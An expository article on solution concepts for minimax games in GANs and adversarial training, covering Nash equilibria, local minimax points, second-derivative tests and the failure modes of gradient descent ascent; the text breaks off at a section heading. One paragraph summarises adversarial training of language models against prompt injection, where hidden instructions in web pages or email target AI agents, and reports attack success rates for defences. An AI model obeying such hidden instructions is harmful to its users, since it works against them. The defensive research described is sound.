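# Solution concepts for GAN and adversarial training beyond global and local minimax points

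## The minimax games behind GANs and adversarial training

A minimax problem is an optimisation problem in which one player chooses x to minimise a quantity and another chooses y to maximise it. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) use this form to produce realistic images and other data, and adversarial training uses it to build classifiers that still work when somebody tampers with their inputs. In both cases x and y are long lists of numbers, such as the weights of a neural network, and a computer adjusts them in small steps. These steps often fail to reach the solution that the minimax formula describes, so researchers have proposed several other definitions of a solution.

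The number between the players is the payoff, f(x, y). The min player controls x and the max player controls y.

### The two objectives

GANs date from 2014, when Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into a sample, for instance an image. The discriminator D takes a sample s and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that s came from the real data. The objective is

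$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{s}[\log D(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where 𝔼 stands for an average, over real samples in one term and over noise in the other. The payoff is high when D gives real samples scores near 1 and generated samples scores near 0. Training the discriminator raises the payoff, and training the generator lowers it by producing samples that D scores as real.

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator can be found separately at each sample s. If s has density a under the real data and b under the generator, it contributes a·log D + b·log(1 − D) to the payoff, and this contribution is largest at D = a/(a + b). Substituting this D into the payoff gives −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the data and generator distributions. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator's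 best choice is to copy the data distribution exactly. The discriminator then outputs ½ everywhere, and the payoff is −log 4, about −1.39.

This argument treats G and D as arbitrary functions, but training adjusts the weights of particular networks, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that "the proofs do not apply" in that case. They also suggested a different loss for the generator. Early in training the discriminator confidently rejects poor samples, so log(1 − D(G(z))) is almost flat and the generator gets very small gradients. Maximizing log D(G(z)) instead has the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients. The two payoffs are then no longer exact opposites, so the game is not strictly minimax. Goodfellow later wrote in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the minimax version is of interest mostly because it is easy to analyse. Other variants keep the minimax form and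 change the payoff. The Wasserstein GAN drops the logarithms and uses the discriminator's average output on real samples minus its average output on generated ones. It also requires that the discriminator's output change no faster than its input. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) analyses this variant alongside the original.

Adversarial training starts from a weakness of ordinary classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network that read 99.2% of test images of handwritten digits correctly (the MNIST dataset). After a simple attack that moved each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, it read 6.4% correctly. Their remedy was to train on the worst allowed version of every input:

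$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,c)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, s + \delta, c)\Big]$$

Here θ is the classifier's weights, s an input, c its correct label, L the loss (large when the classifier is wrong) and δ a change to the input. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For the digits, S contained every change of at most 0.3 per pixel, and for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, every change of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed change, so if it is small for an input, no allowed change to that input can fool the classifier.

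In a GAN, the max player is a single discriminator that applies the same weights to every sample. In adversarial training, the max player chooses y, a collection of separate perturbations, one for each training example, each kept within fixed bounds.

| | GAN | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| x: min player, leader | generator's weights | classifier's weights |
| y: max player, follower | discriminator's weights | changes to the inputs |
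| payoff f(x, y) | how well D separates real from generated samples | average loss on the changed inputs |

The terms "leader" and "follower" come from game theory. In a Stackelberg game, the follower sees the leader's move before responding. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stressed that GANs and adversarial training are both sequential in this way. In adversarial training, the attacker responds to an existing classifier, and in a GAN, the discriminator judges a generator that has already been chosen.

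Both games are still in use, though GANs have a narrower role than they once had. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps, as having replaced GANs as the dominant approach to high-quality synthesis. Discriminators are now used to speed up diffusion. Developers train a fast student model to do in one or a few steps what its slow teacher does in dozens, and a discriminator compares the student's output with the teacher's or with real data. This training can still be unstable, and *AAD-1* (2026), a one-step video generator, uses a warm-up stage without a discriminator to avoid the problem. Adversarial training has meanwhile moved to language models, where a main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read.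 *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a new loss to train Qwen3.6-27B on injections that an automated search had picked as the best of 240 attempts. Attackers with 800 tries per task then succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, compared with 78.8% for the earlier defence Meta-SecAlign. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) avoids the slow search over words by perturbing the numerical vectors that represent them. Companies also use adversarial training for production models. OpenAI used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and ITPro quoted the company as saying that it trains its agent models "against our best automated attacker".

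### Gradients, stationary points and the worst-case function

A small payoff with one number per player is enough to introduce the calculus:

f(x, y) = −x² + 4xy − y²

The gradient of f lists its slope in each variable and points in the direction in which f rises fastest. Here the slope in x is −2x + 4y and the slope in y is 4x − 2y. A stationary point is one where both players' gradients are zero, so neither player can make a first-order gain with a small move. Both slopes are zero only at (0, 0), so this is the only stationary point.

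The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. For a single variable, a curve bends upwards where its second derivative is positive and downwards where it is negative. This payoff has second derivative −2 in both x and y, and a mixed second derivative of 4, which measures how strongly one player's move changes the other player's slope. So with y fixed, x = 0 maximizes the payoff that the min player is trying to minimize.

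The worst-case function changes that picture. For each x, it is the highest payoff the max player could reach against it:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{y} f(x, y)$$

In the example, the max player's best response to x is y = 2x. Substituting gives φ(x) = −x² + 8x² − 4x² = 3x², which is minimized at x = 0. So x = 0 is the min player's best choice if the max player gets to respond and its worst choice if not.

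### Gradient descent ascent

The standard training rule, gradient descent ascent (GDA), moves x down its own slope and y up its own slope:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x f(x_t, y_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \tau\eta\,\nabla_y f(x_t, y_t)$$

Here ∇ₓf and ∇ᵧf are the two players' gradients, η is the min player's step size, and τ is the timescale ratio, the max player's step size divided by the min player's. If the example starts at (1, 0) with both step sizes at 0.1, the slope in x is −2 and the slope in y is 4, so the next point is (1.2, 0.4). The min player has moved away from the solution at 0 because the rule computes its slope with y held fixed.

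If the max player had been at its best response, y = 2, the slope in x would have been −2 + 8 = 6, which is the slope of φ(x) = 3x² at x = 1. This is an instance of Danskin's theorem, which states that, under suitable smoothness conditions, the slope of f in x at the max player's best response equals the slope of the worst-case function φ. Much of the work of training these models is keeping y close enough to a best response that the min player's step points the right way.

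GAN training approximates the inner maximization by taking one or a few discriminator steps for every generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues ruled out training the discriminator to completion because it would require too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset. They took a single step in their experiments, which required the least computation, and reasoned that the discriminator would stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. They also warned that a generator trained too long without updating the discriminator can map many noise inputs to the same output, a failure now known as mode collapse.

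Adversarial training spends much more on the max player. For each batch of examples, Mądry and colleagues started from a random allowed change δ and repeated the step

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_S\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L(\theta, s + \delta, c))\big)$$

which moves every pixel by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls the result back into the allowed set S. They took 40 such steps of size 0.01 on the digits and 7 steps of size 2 on CIFAR10, followed by one ordinary training step for the weights on the attacked images. They then threw the attack away, and the next time an example came round its attack began afresh from a new random point. A discriminator, by contrast, carries its weights over from step to step.

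Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because the networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both gaps, but found empirically that the loss on attacked training images still fell steadily.

### Nash equilibria and global minimax points

A Nash equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (x*, y*) from which neither player gains by moving alone. For every x and y,

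f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*).

A global minimax point replaces the right-hand side. For every x and y,

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ φ(x).

Both definitions require y* to be a best response to x*. A Nash equilibrium also requires x* to minimise the payoff with y fixed at y*, whereas a global minimax point requires x* to minimise the worst-case function φ, which is the payoff after the max player has responded to x. Every Nash equilibrium is a global minimax point, but the converse fails for −x² + 4xy − y². Here (0, 0) is a global minimax point, since φ(x) = 3x². It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y fixed at 0 the payoff is −x², and any change in x lowers it. This payoff has no Nash equilibrium at all, since an interior Nash equilibrium must be a stationary point and (0, 0) is the only one.

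Jin and colleagues give an even simpler example, f(x, y) = sin(x + y). At every stationary point the sine is +1 or −1. The min player gains by moving from a peak and the max player gains by moving from a trough, so no stationary point is a Nash equilibrium. A global minimax point, by contrast, always exists if f is continuous and both players choose from closed and bounded sets. The original GAN game has a Nash equilibrium when the generator can reproduce the data exactly, consisting of a perfect generator and a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that a Nash equilibrium may not exist when the generator is restricted, as it is in regularised GANs in practice.

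The order of play can matter even when both orders have a solution. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2022), in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games*, use the payoff

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy,

where x and y can be any real numbers. Let the min player lead. If it picks any x other than 0, the max player can make xy as large as it likes by choosing a huge y of the same sign, so the worst case is infinite. At x = 0 the payoff is 0 whatever y is. The minimax value is therefore 0.

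If the max player moves first and picks y = 0, the min player faces x⁴/4 − x²/2, which has its lowest value, −¼, at x = 1 and x = −1. If the max player picks any other y, the min player can hold the payoff to −¼ − |y| or lower by choosing x = 1 or x = −1, whichever has the opposite sign to y. So the max player's best choice is y = 0, and the maximin value is −¼.

Moving second never hurts a player in a game like this, and here it gains either player ¼. A Nash equilibrium must solve the game under both orders, which requires the two values to be equal, so this payoff has none. The classical minimax theorem guarantees equal values on bounded sets when f is convex in x (bowl-shaped for every fixed y) and concave in y (hill-shaped for every fixed x), so the order doesn't matter in that case, but there is no such guarantee for neural networks.

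In the same example, gradient methods can leave a global minimax point. The global minimax points are all the pairs (0, y), because any y is a best response to x = 0. But the slope in x at (0, y) is y, so only (0, 0) is stationary. GDA started at (0, 5) moves away on the first step.

### Why trainers rely on local search

Finding a global minimax point takes two hard searches, one inside the other. The outer search minimises φ, which for neural networks is not convex and can have many local minima, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the lowest one in general. The inner search maximises a non-concave function of y, an NP-hard problem for which no efficient algorithm is known. Zhang and colleagues add that φ can have kinks even where f has none. For example, if f = xy and y is between −1 and 1, then φ(x) = |x|, which has a corner at its minimum.

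One compromise is to accept local solutions. This works well enough for the outer minimization, as it does elsewhere in deep learning, but in the inner maximization it changes the objective that x minimizes. If the max player stops at a nearby peak below the global maximum, the payoff there understates the worst case, and the x that minimizes this understated payoff may do poorly against the true one. Any local version of minimax has to account for this error.

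Local solutions can also be hard to compute. In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds a point whose slope is below a tolerance ε in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proves that no comparable guarantee holds for two players when f is neither convex in x nor concave in y. With every variable confined to the interval from 0 to 1, any algorithm that works by evaluating f and its gradient needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations exponential in the number of variables to find an approximately stationary point. If f is concave in y, a polynomial number is enough.

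Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, had shown a few months earlier that the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games. They trace the difference from minimisation to the lack of a progress measure. In minimisation, a falling loss shows progress. When one player lowers the payoff and the other raises it, no quantity has to improve at each step, and the iterates can cycle. They offer this as a deeper reason why GANs are hard to train.

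That may be right, but these are worst-case theorems about payoffs built to be difficult, and they do not establish that the payoffs of actual networks are among them. Difficult payoffs can have a simple form, though. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) lists two results from the same year that extend PPAD-hardness to quadratic payoffs, the family that includes −x² + 4xy − y², when there are many variables. So trainers run GDA or one of its relatives from wherever the networks start and keep whatever point the training reaches. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes these methods as "not exact saddle solvers".

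## What a local minimax point is

To judge whether the point reached by gradient training is a solution, a trainer can check only how the payoff behaves nearby. In ordinary minimisation, a point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower value. With two players, whether a point counts as a local solution also depends on how far the max player may move in response to the min player.

### The definition

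Jin and colleagues dealt with this by using two radii. A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a number δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) shrinking to 0 as δ does, such that for every δ up to δ₀, every x within distance δ of x* and every y within distance δ of y*,

$$f(x^*, y) \le f(x^*, y^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\|v\|\le h(\delta)} f(x, y^* + v) \ge f(x^*, y^*)$$

where v is the max player's move in response to x.

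The left-hand inequality means that no small change in y raises the payoff while x stays at x*, so y* is a local maximum. The right-hand inequality means that if the min player shifts x by up to δ, the max player can respond by shifting y by up to h(δ) to reach a payoff at least as high as the old one. So in a GAN, after any small change to the generator, some small change to the discriminator's weights makes the payoff at least as high as before.

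The max player has its own radius because the units of x and y are unrelated. Take the payoff −x² + xy/2 at (0, 0). If the min player moves to x, the max player needs y = 2x to bring the payoff back to 0. If both players had the same radius, (0, 0) would fail the definition, but it would pass if we measured y in units twice as large, because the payoff would become −x² + xy. Letting h be any function that shrinks to 0 removes this dependence on units.

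There is an equivalent reading that is often easier to use. Define a worst-case function in which the max player can only reach points within ε of y*:

$$\phi_\varepsilon(x) = \max_{\|y-y^*\|\le\varepsilon} f(x, y)$$

Then (x*, y*) is a local minimax point exactly when y* is a local maximum of f(x*, y) and x* is a local minimum of φ_ε for every small enough ε > 0. Jin and colleagues proved this for continuous payoffs, and Zhang and colleagues removed the continuity condition. They describe the min player as guarding against small moves by an opponent whose exact position it does not know, while the max player does the best it can against x*. If both players guard in this way, the result is a local robust point, a broader notion that a later section covers.

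Zhang and colleagues also showed that it is enough to check any one sequence of radii ε that shrinks to 0. Increasing ε can only raise φ_ε, but φ_ε(x*) stays at f(x*, y*) because y* is already the best choice in its neighbourhood. So if x* is a local minimum of φ_ε for one small ε, it is also one for slightly larger ε.

In the running example, −x² + 4xy − y² at (0, 0), the max player can reach its best response y = 2x when |x| ≤ ε/2, so φ_ε(x) = 3x². For larger |x|, the max player goes to the edge of its range, and φ_ε(x) = −x² + 4ε|x| − ε². With ε = 0.1, φ_ε is at least 0 for |x| up to about 0.37 and negative beyond that, so x = 0 is a local minimum. The same is true for every ε > 0, so (0, 0) is a local minimax point, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium.

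Here the max player can deter the min player from moving away without playing its best response. Moving y by 0.27x is enough to keep the payoff above 0, so h(δ) = 0.27δ satisfies the definition.

### The second-derivative test

When both players can move in any direction and the payoff is smooth, every local minimax point is stationary. The slope in y is zero because y* is a local maximum. The slope in x is zero because otherwise the min player could make a small move and gain in proportion to it, and the max player's response, which shrinks to nothing as the move does, could not cancel that gain.

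To go further, let A be the table of second derivatives in x, B the table in y and C the table of mixed derivatives, all taken at a stationary point. If the min player moves by u and the max player by v, the payoff changes by approximately

$$\tfrac12 u^\top A u + u^\top C v + \tfrac12 v^\top B v$$

Suppose B is negative definite, which means that the payoff bends downwards in every direction of y. The max player's best response is then v = −B⁻¹Cᵀu, and substituting it gives a change of ½uᵀ(A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ)u. The min player has no profitable small move if this is positive for every nonzero u. So a stationary point is a local minimax point if

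$$B \prec 0 \quad\text{and}\quad A - CB^{-1}C^\top \succ 0$$

where ≺ 0 stands for negative definite and ≻ 0 for positive definite, its opposite. Jin and colleagues call a stationary point that passes this test a strict local minimax point. The matrix A − CB⁻¹Cᵀ is known as the Schur complement. It is the second derivative of the payoff along the max player's best response.

In the running example A = −2, B = −2 and C = 4, so the Schur complement is −2 + 16/2 = 6, which is the second derivative of 3x². It is positive because the interaction between x and y is strong enough. If the middle term were cxy instead of 4xy, the Schur complement would be −2 + c²/2, which is positive only when c is above 2 or below −2. With c = 1, the point (0, 0) is still stationary, but the min player can lower the value by moving away from it, even after the max player's best response.

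The corresponding test for a local Nash equilibrium is A ≻ 0 and B ≺ 0. When B ≺ 0, the term −CB⁻¹Cᵀ is positive semidefinite, so any point that passes the Nash test also passes the minimax test.

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) reached the same notion at about the same time in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* and named it a differential Stackelberg equilibrium. They write the max player's best response as a function of x and require the min player's payoff along that response to have zero slope and positive curvature. Their definition also applies when the two payoffs are not exact opposites, which matters for GANs because the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for training is not the opposite of the discriminator loss. Strict local minimax points are the points at which GDA is stable once the timescale ratio is large enough, provided B is invertible,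 as the next section explains.

### Nash equilibria as the uniform case

Every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point. At a local Nash equilibrium the min player gains nothing by a small move even if the max player stays where it is, so the definition holds with h(δ) = 0.

Zhang and colleagues showed that a local minimax point is a local Nash equilibrium exactly when it minimizes φ_ε over a single window that works for every ε, however small. They call such points uniform. In the running example, x = 0 minimizes φ_ε only within about 3.7ε of 0. The window extends about 0.37 on either side of 0 when the max player can move by 0.1, but only about 0.0037 when it can move by 0.001, so no single window works for every ε.

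A local Nash equilibrium is always uniform, and the converse holds when the payoff is continuous in y. For any fixed x in the window, φ_ε(x) shrinks to f(x, y*) as ε shrinks to 0. Since φ_ε(x) is never below f(x*, y*), f(x, y*) isn't either. So x* minimises the payoff when y is held at y*, which is the Nash condition. Some continuity is necessary, though upper semicontinuity is enough. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a payoff that equals −x² when y = y* and x² for every other y. At (0, y*), the max player can turn −x² into x² by moving y slightly, so the point is uniform, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. Neural networks with the usual building blocks have continuous payoffs, so this exception does not matter in practice.

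In training, the min player stays at a Nash equilibrium even if the max player doesn't move, but it stays at any other local minimax point only if the max player responds quickly enough to its changes.

### Where local and global solutions part

In ordinary minimisation, a global minimum is always a local minimum. In minimax problems, neither global nor local optimality implies the other.

Jin and colleagues use the payoff 0.2xy − cos(y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. At x = 0 the max player has two equally good choices, y = π and y = −π, each with a payoff of 1. Increasing x raises the peak near π and lowers the peak near −π, and decreasing x does the reverse. The worst-case function equals the height of the higher peak, so it has a corner at x = 0 and its minimum there. Both (0, π) and (0, −π) are therefore global minimax points. But if the max player must stay near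 π, the min player gains by decreasing x. The slope in x is 0.2π, about 0.63, at (0, π) and −0.2π at (0, −π), so neither point is stationary.

The same payoff shows why an older proposal was not fully local. In 1974 Yurii Evtushenko suggested counting a point as a local solution if it is a global minimax point within some neighbourhood. Under that rule (0, −π) qualifies if the neighbourhood is large enough to include the peak near π and fails otherwise, so whether it counts depends on the payoff far from that point.

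A global minimax point can fail to be a local minimax point even if it is stationary. Zhang and colleagues give the example of x³y at (0, 1), with both players free to choose any number. Both slopes are zero there, and the point is a global minimax point because the max player can make the payoff as large as it likes for any x other than 0, while the payoff is always 0 at x = 0. Now suppose the max player must stay within ε of 1, with ε below 1. If x is negative, the max player can do no better than (1 − ε)x³, which is negative. The min player therefore gains by moving left, so (0, 1) is not a local minimax point. The example also shows why the definition needs the condition on h. If the max player could move by 2 however small the min player's move, it could respond to a negative x with y = −1 and make the payoff positive, so (0, 1) would count as a local minimax point.

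A payoff can also have a local minimax point but no global one. In x³ − x − y², the players do not interact, and the max player's best choice is always y = 0. The min player then faces x³ − x, which has a local minimum at x = 1/√3 (about 0.58) but decreases without bound as x goes to minus infinity. So (1/√3, 0) is a local minimax point, and in fact a local Nash equilibrium, but no global minimax point exists.

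Jin and colleagues proved that a global minimax point is also a local minimax point if, for every x, all of the max player's local maxima are global and the payoff is strongly concave around each of them. The max player then never has to jump to a distant maximum. They note that researchers have established properties of this kind for several machine learning problems, citing work on low-rank matrices. The condition is a strong one for a discriminator or an attack on an image classifier, and their theorem does not show that either satisfies it.

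### Why quadratic games mislead

Many papers in this field illustrate their ideas on quadratic payoffs such as −x² + 4xy − y². Zhang and colleagues proved that when x and y can take any value, a quadratic game has a global minimax point if and only if it has a local one, and that its local minimax points are the global ones that are also stationary.

This is because the second derivatives of a quadratic are the same everywhere. For any minimax point to exist, B cannot have a direction in which the payoff curves upwards, because the max player could increase the payoff without limit by moving that way. So for every x the max player faces a concave payoff, with no separate peaks to choose between. The worst-case function is then also quadratic wherever it is finite, and a quadratic with a local minimum is convex, so its local minimum is global. Zhang and colleagues call this a "hidden convexity".

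A global minimax point may not be stationary, so stationarity still has to be checked. For the payoff xy, every pair (0, y) is a global minimax point, but only (0, 0) is stationary, and it is also the only local minimax point.

Neither of the theorem's equivalences holds in general. The payoff x³ − x − y² has a local minimax point but no global one. Zhang and colleagues give a payoff with global minimax points but no local one, −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy. Its global minimax points, (0, 1) and (0, −1), are not stationary, and at its only stationary point, (0, 0), y = 0 locally minimizes the payoff over y instead of maximizing it. The payoff x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy from the previous section has both a minimax and a maximin solution but no Nash equilibrium, which is impossible in a quadratic game.

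Even a quadratic payoff can lose these properties when the players' ranges are bounded, as the attacker's range is in adversarial training. Jin and colleagues take y² − 2xy with both variables between −1 and 1. The payoff is convex in y, so the max player always does best at an end of its range, and the worst-case function is 1 + 2|x|. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1). But when y is near 1, the payoff is close to 1 − 2x and the min player gains by increasing x, while near y = −1 it gains by decreasing x, so the game has no local minimax point.

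Quadratic games are useful for studying how training behaves near a given point, because any smooth payoff is roughly quadratic there. They are a poor guide to whether a solution exists, or whether a local solution is also global. In the running example, (0, 0) is both the only stationary point and the global minimax point, so the example cannot show a conflict between local and global solutions.

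### Calm local minimax points

The second-derivative test is inconclusive when B is singular, meaning that the payoff is flat to second order in some direction of y. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points*, argue that such points may be meaningful in over-parameterised training, where a network has more weights than it needs. Relying on the definition alone also causes a problem, because the definition lets h(δ) shrink arbitrarily slowly.

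*Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore singles out the local minimax points at which h(δ) ≤ κδ for some constant κ, and calls them calm. If the min player moves by δ, the max player can offset any gain by moving at most κδ. One of the paper's examples comes from fair classification, where the min player trains a classifier and the max player puts more weight on whichever category has the higher loss. If the two categories have losses −x³ + x and −x³, and y is the weight on the first, the payoff is −x³ + xy, with y between 0 and 1. At (0, 0) the min player would gain by increasing x if y stayed at 0, so the point is not a local Nash equilibrium. The max player can offset that gain by raising y by as much as x has increased, so the point is calm with κ = 1.

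Every strict local minimax point is calm, but a calm point need not be strict. *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) gives the example of the payoff −x² + 2xy at (0, 0). The response y = x/2 brings the payoff back to 0, so the point is calm with κ = ½. The strict test does not apply because the second derivative in y is 0.

Ma and colleagues also found a local minimax point that is not calm. Their payoff −x² + 2xy³ − y⁶ equals −(x − y³)², so after the min player moves to x, the max player can reach the maximum of 0 only by choosing y to be the cube root of x. For x = 0.001, y is 0.1, a hundred times the min player's move. For x = 0.000001, y is 0.01, ten thousand times the move. No constant κ bounds this ratio as x approaches 0, yet (0, 0) is both a local and a global minimax point.

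Calmness makes it possible to extend the second-derivative test to singular B. Chae and colleagues reason that if B is flat in some direction and the min player's move changes the slope in that direction, the max player can gain by moving along it with no second-order loss, so the min player's move needs no further check. The test therefore checks the Schur complement, with a generalised inverse in place of B⁻¹, only on moves that don't change the slope in any flat direction. They proved that this restricted Schur complement is never negative at a calm local minimax point. In −x² + 2xy, every move by the min player changes the slope in the flat direction, so there is nothing left to check. In −(x − y³)², no move does, since the mixed derivative at (0, 0) is 0, and the restricted Schur complement is −2. In Chae and colleagues' terminology, (0, 0) is therefore a "strict non-minimax point",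 even though it satisfies the definition of Jin and colleagues.

Chae and colleagues suggest that one may treat the calm condition as a refinement of the definition. One argument for this is that second derivatives cannot detect a point like (0, 0) in −(x − y³)². Ma and Ye (2025), in *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems*, go further and argue that many published results on local minimax points rely on calmness without stating it. They also extend the theory to games in which the min player's choice determines which moves the max player can make.

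The objection to calmness is that it depends on how one writes the max player's variable. If we replace y³ by a new variable w, the payoff −(x − y³)² becomes −(x − w)², and the response w = x makes the point calm with κ = 1. The max player has the same choices in both versions. Such a change of variable preserves local minimax points in the sense of Jin and colleagues, but it may not preserve calm ones. This is a drawback for neural networks, because a network's weights are only one of many ways to describe the same function.

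Hu and Simchi-Levi emphasise that the refined test also admits points that are not local minimax. For example, xy + y⁴ passes the test at (0, 0) because the second derivative in y is 0 and the mixed derivative is 1, so every move by the min player changes the slope in the flat direction. But with x = 0 the payoff is y⁴, and the max player gains by moving either way. A method that converges to points passing the test can therefore stop where the max player is at its worst nearby choice. Hu and Simchi-Levi avoid this by comparing payoff values directly as well as following gradients.

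## Why gradient descent ascent misses some minimax points

GDA can converge only to a stationary point, and only if its steps shrink small deviations from that point. Some minimax points are not stationary. Others are stationary, but GDA moves away from them, either for every choice of step sizes or whenever the max player learns too slowly. For some payoffs, no gradient-based method can find even a stationary point in a reasonable time.

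### Minimax points that are not stationary

The last section mentioned a payoff from Zhang and colleagues that has global minimax points but no local one,

$$f(x, y) = -\frac{y^4}{4} + \frac{y^2}{2} - xy$$

where both players can choose any number. If the min player picks x = 0, the payoff is y²/2 − y⁴/4, which has two equally high peaks, at y = 1 and y = −1, each worth ¼. If it picks any other x, the max player can still choose between 1 and −1, and the one with the opposite sign to x gives ¼ + |x|. So the worst case is at least ¼ + |x|, and x = 0 is the min player's only best choice. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1).

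The slope in x is −y, which is −1 at (0, 1), so GDA moves away from this solution even if it starts there. With both step sizes at 0.1, it goes to (0.1, 1) and then to (0.2, 0.99). The payoff drops from 0.25 to about 0.05, but the worst case at x = 0.2 is at least 0.45, because the max player could do far better near y = −1. The max player doesn't get there because it only takes small steps uphill and is already close to the top of the peak near y = 1.

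That peak disappears once x passes about 0.385. The max player then climbs to the other peak, at about y = −1.15, the slope in x changes sign, and x heads back. Raising the timescale ratio doesn't help, since a faster max player only tracks the wrong peak more closely. GDA can't stop at the one stationary point, (0, 0), either, because there the max player is at the bottom of the dip between the two peaks, and any small deviation sends it uphill.

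The cause is the tie between the two peaks, as it was for 0.2xy − cos(y). Danskin's theorem guarantees a zero slope in x at an interior minimum of the worst-case function only when the max player has a single best response. Such ties arise naturally because the min player lowers the highest peak, often until another peak rises to the same height. For example, in adversarial training, weights that keep a classifier from misreading a 4 as a 9 may make it more likely to misread the 4 as a 1.

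A max player that always found the highest peak would remove most of the problem. In the example, the slope in x would always push x back towards 0, and x would stay within about one step of it. Jin and colleagues analysed this method for general smooth payoffs, using an oracle that returns a response within ε of the best one. After T steps, the squared slope of a smoothed version of the worst-case function is on average at most 4ℓε plus a term proportional to 1/√T, where ℓ bounds how quickly the gradient of f can change. So the min player approaches a stationary point of the worst-case function, up to an error that depends on the oracle's accuracy. For a neural network, though, nobody has such an oracle, only gradient steps.

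### Stationary minimax points that repel GDA

The payoff −x² + xy has a solution at (0, 0) that is both a global and a local minimax point. If the min player moves to any other x, the max player can answer with y = x and bring the payoff back to 0. Both slopes are zero there, since the slope in x is −2x + y and the slope in y is x. Let α₁ be the min player's step size and α₂ the max player's. One step of GDA is then

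$$\begin{pmatrix} x_{t+1} \\ y_{t+1} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + 2\alpha_1 & -\alpha_1 \\ \alpha_2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x_t \\ y_t \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix, 1 + 2α₁ + α₁α₂, is the factor by which one GDA step multiplies areas. It exceeds 1 for all positive step sizes, so a small disc of starting points around (0, 0) grows in area at every step instead of shrinking to the solution. Both eigenvalues also have absolute values greater than 1, so GDA converges only if it starts at (0, 0). With both step sizes at 0.1, the determinant is 1.21, and GDA started at (1, 0) is more than 22 times as far from the solution after 20 steps.

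A larger step size α₂ for the max player makes the instability worse, because the determinant grows with α₂. The payoff depends on y only through the interaction term, so it has no peak in y where the max player could settle. Its slope in y is x for every y, so the max player keeps raising y as long as x is positive, even when y is already large enough to make the min player reverse direction. Smaller steps slow the iterates' escape but don't prevent it.

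Updating the players in turn does not help either. If x moves first and y then responds to the new x, the step is a product of two matrices with determinants 1 + 2α₁ and 1, so its determinant still exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues proved that GDA fails on this payoff for every choice of settings, including with alternating updates and with momentum, where each step keeps part of the previous one. Extragradient methods, which a later section covers, can reach the point, but only if the max player's step is not too small.

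The payoff xy fails in a milder way. Its slopes are y and x, and the update matrix has determinant 1 + α₁α₂. If the two step sizes are equal to α, the squared distance from (0, 0) grows by a factor of exactly 1 + α² at each step:

$$(x - \alpha y)^2 + (y + \alpha x)^2 = (1 + \alpha^2)(x^2 + y^2)$$

With α = 0.1, the distance from (0, 0) doubles about every 140 steps. Changing α over time doesn't make the method converge, because the factor by which each step multiplies this distance is never below 1. In the limit of very small steps, the iterates circle (0, 0) at a constant distance. Alternating updates don't converge either, because their update matrix has determinant 1.

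This failure is more surprising than the previous one because (0, 0) is a Nash equilibrium of xy, and the payoff is convex in x and concave in y, which theory treats as the easy case. It also occurs in a simple GAN. Suppose all the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at x, and the discriminator scores a sample s as ys. The Wasserstein GAN payoff is then −xy, the same game with the sign of y reversed. GDA spirals away from the solution, the perfect generator x = 0.

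In a large network, some directions may shrink while others grow, and a single growing direction is usually enough to prevent convergence. Jin and colleagues quote a 2018 theorem of Daskalakis and Panageas, which states that if the step size is small enough for the payoff, the starting points from which GDA converges to such an unstable point have volume zero. GDA with a random initialisation therefore almost surely doesn't converge to one.

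### How fast the max player must learn

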